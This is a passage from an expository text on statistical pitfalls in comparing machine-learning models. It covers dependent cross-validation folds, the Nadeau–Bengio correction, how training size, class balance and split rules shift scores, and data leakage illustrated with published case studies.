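The 200 measurements per tagger contain much less information than 200 separate experiments would. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each test fold is part of the training set in the other nine rounds. With repeated random splits, even the test sets overlap. If one split happens to favour the new model, the others are likely to favour it too, because they reuse the same limited set of examples.

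An ordinary t-test ignores this. It takes the differences between two models on k splits, calculates their variance, and divides by k to get the variance of the average. If the differences have a true variance σ² and any two of them have a correlation ρ, the variance of the average is really

> σ² × ( 1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k )

As the number of splits grows, the first part goes to zero but the second approaches ρσ². Correlated results also lie closer together than independent ones, so the variance s² that researchers see among their k differences is on average only σ²(1 − ρ).

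Nobody can work out both σ² and ρ from one ordinary cross-validation, because the k differences supply only an average and a spread. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio dealt with this in 2003 by assuming that ρ equals the share of the data in the test set. Substituting that share into the two expressions gives the corrected formula:

> variance of the average = s² × ( 1/k + n_test / n_train )

For ten random 80/20 splits, the corrected resampled t-test multiplies the sample variance of the score differences by 1/10 + 20/80 = 0.35, while the ordinary t-test multiplies it by 0.10. The corrected variance of the mean difference is therefore 3.5 times larger, and its standard error is about 1.9 times larger.

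Suppose a new model beats a rerun baseline by an average of 2.0 points over the ten splits, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The ordinary standard error is 2.0 × √0.10 = 0.63 points. The average gap is 3.2 times that, well above the 2.26 needed for significance in a t-test on ten values. The corrected standard error is 2.0 × √0.35 = 1.18 points, and the gap is only 1.7 times that, so it is no longer significant. Adding splits reduces the corrected error only slightly. With 1,000 splits, the ordinary standard error would shrink to 0.06 points, but the corrected one would still be 1.0. For a single ten-fold cross-validation, the factor under the square root is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.21 instead of 0.35, and the corrected standard error is about 1.45 times the ordinary one.

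Most researchers who test for significance leave the correction out. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined studies from high-impact journals that compared models by cross-validation. Of the 210 that described a test on fold results clearly enough to judge, 204 treated the folds as independent. More than half of the 1,875 studies that compared models did not clearly report any test or confidence interval.

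To measure how often a t-test finds a difference that isn't there, the team made two copies of a dataset and shuffled the labels of the same share of examples in each, choosing the examples separately. They then trained the same algorithm on both copies. Neither copy has an advantage, so any significant difference is a false alarm, and a sound test should raise one at most 5% of the time. Across 420 variations of this set-up, the ordinary t-test raised one about 19% of the time with a single ten-fold cross-validation. The rate rose to 77% when the team repeated the cross-validation 30 times, a practice many guides recommend for stability.

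The Nadeau–Bengio correction helped a great deal, but its false-alarm rate was still clearly above 5% in 19% of the variations with five folds and in 44% with ten. In a second kind of simulation the rate stayed within bounds, so the correction's reliability depends on how close the true correlation is to the assumed one. Zeng and colleagues propose avoiding the assumption by splitting the data into two halves and cross-validating within each. The halves share no examples, so their results are independent, and repeating the procedure lets researchers estimate the variance and the correlation directly. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory: ordinary confidence intervals for an average over many splits work in many applications but can be too narrow when researchers compare two models.

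A copied cross-validation average has one advantage over a copied score from a single split. If both papers used every example in the same dataset, both averages cover the same test examples, so much of the chance variation from the choice of test examples cancels out when the averages are compared. But the reader still lacks the fold-by-fold differences that the corrected test needs, and can't calculate how much of the variation cancels.

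### What repeated splitting can achieve

Repeated splitting is still useful even though the folds are dependent. Eve and colleagues measured how useful by calculating how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. They needed datasets large enough to give a nearly exact answer for comparison, so they used simulated data, about 295,000 image patches from tissue scans, and 650,000 restaurant and business reviews. They then drew small samples from each dataset and treated each sample as if it were all the data available.

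On simulated data with 1,000 training examples, averaging over 200 random 80/20 splits was as precise as using a single test set about 5 times larger for ridge regression, a stable linear method. The equivalent test set was 10 times larger for a small neural network and 15 times larger for a method that draws random features at every fit. On the real datasets, 20 splits were equivalent to a test set up to about 11 times larger. Under the assumption behind the Nadeau–Bengio correction, the gain from 80/20 splits can't exceed 5 times. Ridge regression reached almost exactly that limit, but methods whose fit varies more from one training set to the next can well exceed it, because their errors on different splits are less correlated.

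These figures describe the precision of one method's score. Eve and colleagues found that using several splits also ranked two methods correctly more often than using one split, when the methods clearly differed. But a significance test within a single study often failed to confirm that ranking, and adding splits did not help it do so at these sample sizes.

One of their comparisons shows how a single split can mislead even with a large test set. They trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of reviews from 3,000 training examples. BERT had the slightly higher average score, but on a single split XLM-RoBERTa came out ahead in roughly 70% to 85% of runs, and adding test data did not change this. XLM-RoBERTa usually won by a little and occasionally failed badly. Averaging over 20 splits took in some of these failures, and BERT then came first in 56% of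 runs, only slightly better than chance but up from 24% with one split. A baseline score copied from a single split will usually come from a run that went well, so it may overstate the average performance of an unstable model.

Benchmarks that combine many datasets give steadier rankings. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables that contain text, estimates that rankings from two separate sets of 54 datasets would agree with a Kendall's tau of 0.86. Tau is 1 minus twice the share of model pairs that change order, so about 7% of pairs would change order.

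Rankings are less stable on a single dataset. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 tabular datasets, with up to 60 splits for the smallest ones. Using only the first split of each dataset gave a similar overall ranking, but the results within individual datasets were less than half as stable as those from a small, carefully chosen set of splits. Papers that copy a baseline's score usually make a claim about one dataset, where a single split is least reliable.

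The type of split can matter even more than the draw. The same team used random splits on two datasets that called for grouped splits. Tau between the random-split and grouped-split rankings was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, which means 20% to 26% of model pairs changed places. The team picked these two datasets as illustrations, so they may not be typical. But if a paper reports only "80/20", readers can't rule out this kind of mismatch.

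### Rankings often survive a new test set

There are serious reasons to worry less. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They collected new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested a wide range of published models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The new test sets had 2,000 and 10,000 images respectively, so sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop.

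The ranking hardly changed. Accuracy on the new test sets rose almost linearly with accuracy on the old ones. Each point of difference between models on the old test set became about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost more if researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the originals.

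Later work supports the same pattern. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. One of his examples is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise finds that ImageNet rankings are a sounder basis than ImageNet error rates for conclusions about other image tasks. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) tested models on samples with different characteristics and found that those differences affected rankings less than scores.

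Rankings of current AI agents also stayed similar when their scores changed. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranked 25 entries on public tasks and again on held-out tasks. The two rankings had a tau of 0.87, although the scores differed by 2.7 points on average. When each pair of entries was compared only on tasks that both could solve alone, the higher-ranked entry won in 294 of 300 pairs.

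All these studies tested every model on the same examples each time. When Recht and colleagues moved to harder images, every model lost points together, and the order survived. In a comparison with a copied score from another split, only one of the two models moves. If h is the number of points that a test set adds to or takes from a typical model's score, and a and b are the scores of the new model and the baseline on a test set of ordinary difficulty, then

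> new model's score = a + h₁
> baseline's score = b + h₂
> published gap = (a − b) + (h₁ − h₂)

On a shared test set, h₁ and h₂ are equal and cancel. The evidence that rankings replicate shows that a − b usually keeps its sign from one test set to another. It gives no information about h₁ − h₂, which is unknown when a split is unreported.

In the ImageNet results, comparing scores from different test sets can make the better model look worse. PNASNet, the best model on the original test set, had an accuracy of 82.9% there and 72.2% on the new images. VGG-19, an older model, had 74.2% and 61.9%. PNASNet therefore led by 8.7 points on the original images and by 10.3 on the new ones. But if its developers had tested it only on the new images and copied VGG-19's score from the original ones, PNASNet would have seemed 2.0 points worse.

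Two random splits of one dataset will rarely differ this much, because they draw on the same pool of examples and differ in difficulty only by chance. But on test sets of 506 texts, chance can produce a gap of about 6 points, which is larger than most claimed improvements. Models with similar scores can also change order even when they are tested on the same examples. NASNet-Large ranked fourth on the original ImageNet test set, 0.4 points behind PNASNet, but first on the new images, where PNASNet fell to third. The old and new rankings agree strongly largely because they include models that were many points apart, whereas a new method and the baseline it is meant to beat are often much closer.

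## How training-set size and test-set composition create a gap

Chance differences between splits shrink when researchers use larger test sets or average over more splits, but differences caused by training-set size or test-set composition do not. If one group trains on more examples than another, or tests on a set with more positive cases or cases less similar to the training data, repeating the experiment will reproduce the same distortion, even if neither group has made a mistake.

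### Training size

A learning curve shows how a method's error changes with the number of training examples. Each point is the average error on new data over many training sets of that size. Researchers usually describe the curve with a power law:

> error(N) = a × N^(−b) + c

N is the number of training examples. The floor, c, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponent, b, determines how fast the rest of the error shrinks. With b = 0.3, doubling the training set removes 19% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about ten times as much data.

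Suppose two groups use the same method and hold out the same fifth of a dataset for testing. The first group trains on the remaining 80%. The second takes a fifth of that remainder for validation and trains on 64%. If the exponent is 0.3, the floor is zero and the first group's error is 0.40, the second group's error is

> 0.40 × (0.64 / 0.80)^(−0.3) = 0.40 × 1.069 = 0.428

The error rises to about 0.43, so the same method appears 2.8 points less accurate. In the earlier example with 2,530 texts, the new model had an accuracy of 65% and the baseline 61%. If the new model trained on 80% of the texts and the baseline on 64%, then under the same assumptions the baseline would have reached about 63.5% with the larger training set, and the gap would be 1.5 points instead of 4.

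The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. This table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from training on 64% instead of 80% when the error at 80% is 0.40:

| Exponent | No floor | Floor of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.4 |

Recent evidence suggests that a power law describes most learning curves, but that no single exponent fits them all. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) fits power laws to 71 learning curves from nine methods on eight datasets, using training sets of at least 10,000 examples. For data on cooking times, map routing and weather, the fitted curves explained about 99% of the variation in error, with exponents between 0.16 and 0.18. For delivery times, the fit was nearly as good, but the exponent was 0.0055, so ten times as much data would cut the error by at most 1.3%. The assumed exponent of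 0.3 is on the high side for large tables of this kind.

*How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, also found that a power law fitted better than a straight line or an exponential curve. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that all 1,648 of its fits converged. Convergence is limited evidence that the curves describe the data well, because a curve with three adjustable parameters can usually be fitted to seven points even if it describes them poorly.

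This shape has theoretical support. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), error falls exponentially only under strong assumptions, such as a clear margin between the classes or deliberately chosen training examples. In high-dimensional problems, the exponent tends to be small, so doubling the data helps little.

Some curves don't follow the pattern. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for 24 learning methods on 72 datasets, repeating each measurement 25 times. About 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that error rose at some point as the training set grew, or the gains from extra data did not steadily diminish. The test was strict, so the true share could be higher.

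The problem was concentrated in a few methods. It affected 1.5% of curves for decision trees and 5.3% for logistic regression, but 28% for a simple neural network and 38% for linear discriminant analysis, an old and common baseline. With linear discriminant analysis, error can peak when the number of training examples is close to the number of input features, so a reader can't assume that a smaller training set lowered the baseline's score. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout, and they don't know whether tuning would remove the effect.

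### Validation data and split ratios

Authors can avoid losing the validation examples by choosing their settings first and then retraining on the training and validation sets together. They often don't report whether they did this. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) measured the difference retraining made for SASRec+, a recommender system that predicts which item a user will choose next. They scored it with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the right item is at the top of the list.

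On reviews of beauty products, retraining with the validation data included raised the score from 0.022 to 0.040, a gain of 82%. But the validation set contained the most recent part of the training period, so retraining gave the model newer data as well as more of it. When the team took the validation data from randomly chosen users instead, retraining changed the score by less than 3%, but that validation set held under 5% of the users, so retraining added much less data. In one set-up on a shopping dataset, retraining lowered the score by 13%. These results don't isolate the effect of training size, but they show that an unreported retraining step can change a score substantially.

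The ratio also varies, even among researchers who use the same datasets. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed research on making classifiers fairer. Of the 324 papers with experiments, 77% used Adult, a set of US census records, and 51% used COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records. Only 232 of the 324 gave any information about the split. The table lists the common ratios and the error each would produce if the exponent were 0.3, the floor were zero and the error at 80% were 0.40.

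| Training/test ratio | Papers | Illustrative error |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 39 | 0.400 |
| 75/25 | 5 | 0.408 |
| 70/30 | 35 | 0.416 |
| 67/33 | 16 | 0.422 |
| 60/40 | 5 | 0.436 |
| 50/50 | 11 | 0.461 |

Another 47 papers used cross-validation, mostly with five or ten folds, and 23 used unusual sizes. On Adult, one team trained on 28,222 records and another on 5,000. Hort and colleagues counted ratios by paper, not by dataset, but so many of the papers used Adult that most of these ratios have probably been applied to it. They suggest that some of the 92 papers without split information may have used a default split supplied with the dataset.

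### Class balance

The clinic's model had a higher F1 on a test set with more urgent messages, and a formula gives the size of this effect for any classifier. Let π be the share of positive examples in the test set, t the recall (true-positive rate) and f the false-positive rate (the share of negatives that the classifier flags as positive).

As a share of all test examples, the true positives are πt and the false positives are (1 − π)f. Putting precision and recall into the definition of F1 and simplifying gives

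> F1 = 2 × true positives / (flagged + positives)

The flagged share is πt + (1 − π)f and the positive share is π, so

> F1 = 2πt / ( π(1 + t) + (1 − π)f )

Suppose a classifier flags 60% of positives and 5% of negatives. On a test set with 7% positives, its F1 is 0.084 / (0.112 + 0.0465) = 0.53. With 12% positives, it is 0.144 / (0.192 + 0.044) = 0.61. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second test set produces more true positives relative to false positives.

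| Share of positives | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 92.6% |
| 12% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 90.8% |

Accuracy falls instead, because this classifier recognises negatives better than positives and the second test set has fewer negatives. Macro F1 still rises, but by less than F1. F1 would rise from 0.13 to 0.21 even for a classifier that flags everything.

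If 7% of the texts in a dataset are positive, a random test set of 506 texts is unlikely to be 12% positive. The share of positives in such a test set has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so 12% would be more than four standard deviations away. The difference is more likely to come from a decision about how to prepare the data. One group may have dropped some of the negatives to balance the classes, merged two categories, or filtered out short texts that were mostly negative. A stratified split, which keeps the share of each class the same in every set, prevents chance differences but not differences caused by these decisions.

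### Splitting rules and test difficulty

The rule for choosing test examples determines how closely they resemble the training examples. A random split makes the two sets about as similar as the dataset allows. A split by time puts earlier examples in the training set and later ones, which may involve new products or habits, in the test set. A split by user tests the model on people who don't appear in the training set. Chemists often group molecules by scaffold, the core of rings and linking atoms that remains after removing the side chains, so that the model is tested on unfamiliar cores. Scores are usually higher on random splits, partly because the training set contains examples very similar to the test examples.

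Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on recommender systems, where researchers split the same data by many different rules. In *Exploring Data Splitting Strategies for the Evaluation of Recommendation Models*, Meng, McCreadie and colleagues (2020) compared seven recommenders on two sets of grocery purchases. They tested each one on every user's last item, on every user's last basket, and on all purchases after a fixed date.

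On one of the datasets, BPR, a method from 2009, had an NDCG of 0.14 on the last-item test, the lowest of the seven, but 0.53 on purchases after the fixed date. Triple2Vec, from 2018, had the highest score on the last-item test, 0.30. Researchers who copied that 0.30 and tested BPR on the later purchases would conclude that BPR was far better, although Triple2Vec beat it under all three rules.

Triple2Vec also lost first place on that dataset to another model, VBCAR, under both of the other rules. Seven models are too few to rule out chance, so Meng and colleagues also trained 230 versions of three of the models with different settings. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two rules ranged from 0.53 to 0.76, so 12% to 24% of pairs changed order. Training-set size may have contributed as well as test difficulty. On the other dataset, the last-item rule left 444,207 purchases for training,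 while the fixed-date rule, with its stricter filters, left 83,374.

Gusak and colleagues made a similar comparison on eight datasets, using SASRec+ and two other models that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. For their reference, they trained on everything before a fixed date and then tested on each later choice in turn. Rankings from the last-item test had an average tau of 0.71 with this reference, so about 14% of pairs changed order. Rankings from a test on one randomly chosen later item per user had a tau of 0.91. Since that test uses the same period and the same trained models as the reference, the disagreement between them roughly indicates how much sampling alone can change the rankings. Most of the disagreement with the last-item test therefore seems systematic.

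These figures overstate the practical damage, because the last-item test gave a ranking close to the reference when the team compared only the best version of each model. A less visible choice, how to group the test items, did more harm. On one set of film ratings, SASRec+ came first when each of a user's later films was a separate test and last when all of them counted as a single target. The cut-off date was the same in both cases, so "split by time" would have described either accurately.

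*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) found the same ambiguity across the field. The team classified 1,497 combinations of paper and dataset from 517 papers. Of these, 57% used some kind of random split and 27% split by time. Only 3.7% had no rule that the team could identify, but papers use the same name for different procedures. A "temporal" split may set one date for everyone or a separate date for each user, and authors may or may not remove test items that never occur in the training set. A further 8.4% used a split that came with the dataset or from earlier work, and the rule behind it is sometimes unknown.

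### Deliberately hard test sets

Researchers can also make a test set hard on purpose. *BenchMake* (Barnard, 2025) describes a program that finds extreme points in a dataset and puts the real examples closest to them in the test set. Barnard tried it on ten scientific datasets, including tables, molecules, medical images and sensor readings. For each dataset, Barnard compared the program's split with the established split, where one existed, and with 20 random splits of the same size, using a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) with untuned settings.

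The model scored lower on eight of the ten BenchMake test sets. This may be partly because moving unusual examples into the test set removes them from the training set, so the model has fewer of them to learn from. Barnard used only one type of model, so the experiment shows that scores depend on the choice of test examples but cannot show whether model rankings do.

Barnard also calculated seven statistics for how much the test examples differed from the training examples, but they were an unreliable guide to difficulty. For two sets of molecules, the BenchMake split was almost indistinguishable from a random one by these measures, yet the model did worse on it. For a set of cancer-cell measurements, the test examples were clearly different from the training examples, but the model did about as well as on random splits. So a paper's statement that its test set resembles its training set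 does not show that the test was of ordinary difficulty.

### Which differences can be corrected afterwards

Class balance is the easiest to correct. If a paper reports the precision P, the recall t and the share of positives π, the reader can work out the false-positive rate:

> f = πt(1 − P) / ( P(1 − π) )

The formula for F1 then gives the score at any other share of positives, provided the classifier's error rates stay the same. If the paper reports only F1 and the share of positives, many combinations of t and f fit. An F1 of 0.53 with 7% positives could become anything from 0.53, if the classifier makes no false positives, to 0.67, if it finds every positive, when the share rises to 12%.

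Differences in training size can be partly corrected. Researchers who know how many examples the baseline was trained on can train their own model on the same number, without running the baseline. A reader can only estimate the effect from a learning curve. If the paper includes one for the new model, its exponent may be a fair guess for the baseline too. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, giving all methods on a dataset the same exponent made the fit only slightly worse on seven of the eight datasets. But each method kept its own floor, and the baseline's floor is usually unknown. In the example of training on 80% or 64%, a floor of 0.20 halves the correction.

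Readers can't use the published scores to correct for differences in test difficulty, because a harder test doesn't affect all models equally. In the grocery data, moving from the last-item test to the fixed-date test multiplied Triple2Vec's NDCG by 2.2 and that of another model, NGCF, by 4.1. Multiplying Triple2Vec's last-item score by NGCF's factor would give 1.24, but NDCG can't exceed 1.

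## How overlap with the test data and tuning on it raise a score

A test set of ordinary size and difficulty can give a score that is too high. The training data may have included some of the test examples, or very similar ones. Researchers may also have looked at the test score while choosing the model. Both are forms of leakage, and either can go unnoticed when a paper doesn't describe its split.

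Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted the errors that reviewers had found in 17 fields into eight types. The table gives an invented clinical example of each type.

| Type of leakage | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| No test set | The team measures the model on its own training messages |
| Preprocessing before the split | The team fills in missing patient ages using all 1,000 messages |
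| Feature selection before the split | The team picks the 50 words that best predict urgency in all 1,000 messages |
| Duplicates | A patient sends the same message twice, and one copy lands in each set |
| Illegitimate features | The model sees how quickly a nurse called the patient back |
| Temporal leakage | The team trains on June's messages and tests on March's |
| Dependent examples | One patient has messages in both sets |
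| Biased test sample | The team leaves out messages on which two nurses disagreed |

The last type is leakage only in a loose sense, since nothing passes from the test data to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes the score higher than the model would get on the messages the clinic will receive. Tuning on the test set has no row of its own. It is most similar to having no test set, because examples used to choose a model can't also give an independent measurement of it.

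Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 papers affected by leakage in their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, and 294 in the journal version. Their running list, on a Princeton University web page with the same title as the preprint, has 41 papers from 30 fields that report such errors, affecting 648 papers. That count dates from May 2024, so it leaves out the more recent audits discussed below.

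The total of 648 papers doesn't show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had already found problems, not a random sample. A single review of legal prediction accounts for 156 of the papers. The total also depends on what counts as an error. One radiology review contributed 62 papers to the preprint's count but only 16 to the current list. However, most reviewers read the papers but not the code, so they probably missed many errors.

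### Copies and related examples on both sides

A model that has memorised a training message will label an identical test message correctly even if it has learned nothing general about urgency. Let q be the share of test examples with a copy in the training set, m the model's accuracy on those examples, and a its accuracy on the rest. If the copied examples are otherwise no easier than the others, then

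> published accuracy = (1 − q)a + qm
> inflation = q(m − a)

Suppose a tenth of the test texts in the 506-text example had copies in the training set, and the model labeled all of them correctly because of this. If its accuracy on the other texts were 0.61, the same as the baseline's score, it would score 0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.649 overall. Duplicates alone could therefore produce almost all of the 4-point gap.

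Messages from the same patient cause a similar problem even when they aren't identical. If one patient writes every month about the same prescription, and the nurse always marks the message routine, a model can learn to recognise that patient's phrasing. This helps it classify the patient's other messages but not messages from new patients. A grouped split prevents this. But Kapoor and Narayanan allow an exception when the researchers' claim is about the same people. If the clinic plans to use the model only for its current patients, it is fair to test it on new messages from those patients.

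Leakage through similar examples is harder to rule out than exact duplication because similarity is a matter of degree. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for identifying molecules from their mass spectra, points out that a split can keep the test molecules themselves out of the training data and still leave many similar molecules in it. The audit also found leakage through shared components, such as a separate program that predicts a molecule's formula and has its own training data.

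### Preparing the data before splitting it

Oversampling means repeating examples of a rare class so that they have more influence on training. Suppose the clinic has 200 urgent and 800 routine messages. The team repeats each urgent message until there are four copies, which gives 800 messages in each class, and only then splits the data randomly 80/20. If one copy of an urgent message is in the test set, the chance that the other three are all there too is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of the urgent test messages therefore have at least one copy in the training set.

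Oversampling also makes half of the test messages urgent, instead of one-fifth. At the error rates of the clinic's model, this change would raise its F1 on urgent messages from 0.67 to 0.80 even if the model learned nothing from the copies. The team can avoid both problems by splitting the data first and oversampling only the training set.

A random split of dated examples lets a model train on examples written later than some of those in the test set. If a new vaccine arrives in October, patients will start to send their clinic messages about its side effects. A random split puts some of those messages in the training set and others in the test set, so the vaccine's name is already in the training data when the model is tested. A model the clinic started using in September would not have that advantage. A reader who knows only the split ratio can't tell whether the training data ended before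 the test data began.

### Leakage in research on civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan's case study shows how an error in preparing data can reverse a comparison. They found 12 papers that predicted civil wars, used separate training and test data, and came with complete code and data. Four contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

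In the earliest of the four, from 2016, Muchlinski and colleagues compared a random forest with three logistic regression models. More than 95% of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values. They filled the gaps by running a program on the training and test data together, with the outcome, war or peace, as one of its inputs. The filled-in test values therefore depended on the outcomes the models were supposed to predict.

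For peaceful years, many of the invented values fell within a narrow range. A random forest can learn that values in that range indicate peace. Logistic regression can learn only that the risk rises or falls as a variable increases, so it gained less from the leak. The table gives each model's AUC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen outbreak of war as riskier than a randomly chosen case of peace, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

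| Model | Published | Rerun with the leak | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

All four models had the same test data, but the leak raised their scores by different amounts. After the correction, the random forest's score fell by 0.31, while the logistic regression models' scores fell by between 0.14 and 0.26. A comparison on a shared test set can therefore still be biased when a leak raises one method's score more than another's.

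Two later papers reused the filled-in dataset and so repeated the error. In one of them, the best complex model's lead over the best logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 after correction. In the other, a random forest led by 0.91 to 0.77 before correction and trailed by 0.75 to 0.79 after it. The fourth paper had a different problem, which was that its models used variables that partly recorded the war itself, including one that marked whether a war had begun. Without those variables, none of its models was more accurate than a rule that repeats the previous year's outcome.

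The corrected numbers only approximate the leak's effect. To fix the 2016 paper, Kapoor and Narayanan had to fill in missing values with a different program, which may have changed the scores in other ways, and they don't recommend testing any model on data that are 95% missing. But the overall pattern holds across all four papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also found that nobody could have caught these errors from the papers alone, so they propose "model info sheets", in which authors explain why each type of leakage is absent.

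### Choosing settings on the test set

Tuning on the test set can raise a score even when the training and test sets don't overlap. Choosing the version of a model with the highest test score produces the winner's curse within a single paper. Suppose researchers try several equally good settings, and each measured score is the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest of 10 scores then exceeds the true score by about 1.5σ on average, and the highest of 50 by about 2.2σ.

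Independent errors are the extreme case. All the settings face the same test texts, so they share part of their error. The shared part doesn't help any setting to win, and only the part that differs between settings matters. Let c be the multiple of σ for independent errors (1.54 for 10 settings) and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two settings. Then

> average inflation = c × σ × √(1 − ρ)

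With a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half as large as with independent errors. A reader will rarely know the correlation, but can think about how often two settings would disagree. By the paired formula, two equally good settings that disagree on a share d of n examples have a gap with variance d/n. The variance of that gap is also 2σ²(1 − ρ), so

> average inflation = c × √( d / 2n )

The next table applies this to settings with a true accuracy of 0.61, tested on 506 texts. Its last three columns give the average inflation in percentage points.

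| Settings tried | c | Independent errors | 20% disagreement | 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

With 50 settings and 20% disagreement, tuning on the test set would account for most of a 4-point gap. The effect is smaller for checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during one training run, because neighbouring checkpoints make mostly the same mistakes. It is also smaller if some settings really are better, because part of the winner's lead is then real. But an automated search that chooses each new setting based on earlier test scores may fit the test set more closely than the same number of unguided tries.

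Choosing a model on a validation set involves just as much luck as choosing one on the test set, but the luck inflates the chosen model's validation score and leaves its test score a fair estimate.

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) deliberately tuned their own models on test data in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*. They used Therapeutics Data Commons, a collection of drug-discovery datasets whose standard test sets are fully public. Choosing the models' input features and settings on these test sets could substantially raise their scores and leaderboard ranks.

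They also examined the ten models that held the top three places across the collection's 22 leaderboards for drug absorption, toxicity and related properties. Only three passed every check. Three others had direct or indirect leakage, and the other four failed for reasons such as missing code or software that no longer ran.

The team includes researchers from a company, Receptor.AI, and presents its own models as examples of fair evaluation, so it has some interest in the result. It also made minor use of the test set itself, because it skipped further tuning wherever a model already ranked first on the leaderboard, and that rank depends on the test score. This shows how easily test scores can influence tuning decisions, even when researchers are looking for leakage.

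### Two published scores after correction

Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, found experiments that had the same speakers in the training and test data and were also tuned on the test set. They studied models that combine several kinds of input, such as sound and video. One of their datasets, CREMA-D, contains 7,442 clips of actors expressing six emotions. Its publishers provide no standard cross-validation split and only advise researchers to keep each speaker on one side of the split.

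The official code for two methods, DGL and ARL, used a split with the same speakers in the training and test sets, and chose checkpoints by their test scores. Rheude and colleagues replaced the split with one that gave 60% of the data to training and 20% each to validation and testing, with no speaker in more than one set, and chose checkpoints on the validation set. DGL's accuracy fell from 77.48% to 67.3%, and ARL's from 76.61% to 65.9%.

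They made both corrections together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. A rough calculation suggests that shared speakers mattered more than the choice of checkpoint. A fifth of CREMA-D is about 1,490 clips, which gives σ = 1.2 points at an accuracy of 67%. Choosing the best of 50 checkpoints with independent errors would add about 2.7 points, or 3.9 points on a test set half that size. The new split may also have left less data for training. If the old one used 80% of the clips, an exponent of 0.3 and a floor of zero imply that this lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Shared speakers would then account for roughly four to six points of each drop, though chance differences between the speakers in the two test sets could change this figure.

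The corrections didn't change the order of DGL and ARL, but they reversed another ranking. AUG, a method from a 2025 conference paper, appeared to beat a simple baseline on CREMA-D under the old protocol. In cross-validation with different speakers in the training and test data, AUG scored 61.1% and the baseline 67.2%. A model that used only audio scored 60.8%, so AUG's use of video added almost nothing.

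Rheude and colleagues designed the simple baseline themselves and began tuning the other methods from settings that suited the baseline. To check whether this put AUG at a disadvantage, they retuned AUG over a much wider range of settings and, separately, with another training algorithm, but neither changed the conclusion.

### Leakage in standard splits

A standard split makes two scores easier to compare, but it can contain leakage too. The UCR archive is the main benchmark collection for classifying time series, such as heart traces or motion-sensor readings. It has 128 datasets, each with its own training and test sets. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced every dataset to its origin and found leakage in 41.

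In 17 datasets, at least one test series was identical to a training series. The worst case highlighted was PowerCons, where 67 of the 180 test series had exact copies in the training set. If a model classified all 67 correctly because of the copies and had an accuracy of 80% on the rest, the copies would raise its score by 7.4 points. The MiniRocket classifier's accuracy fell on several datasets after it was retrained without the duplicates.

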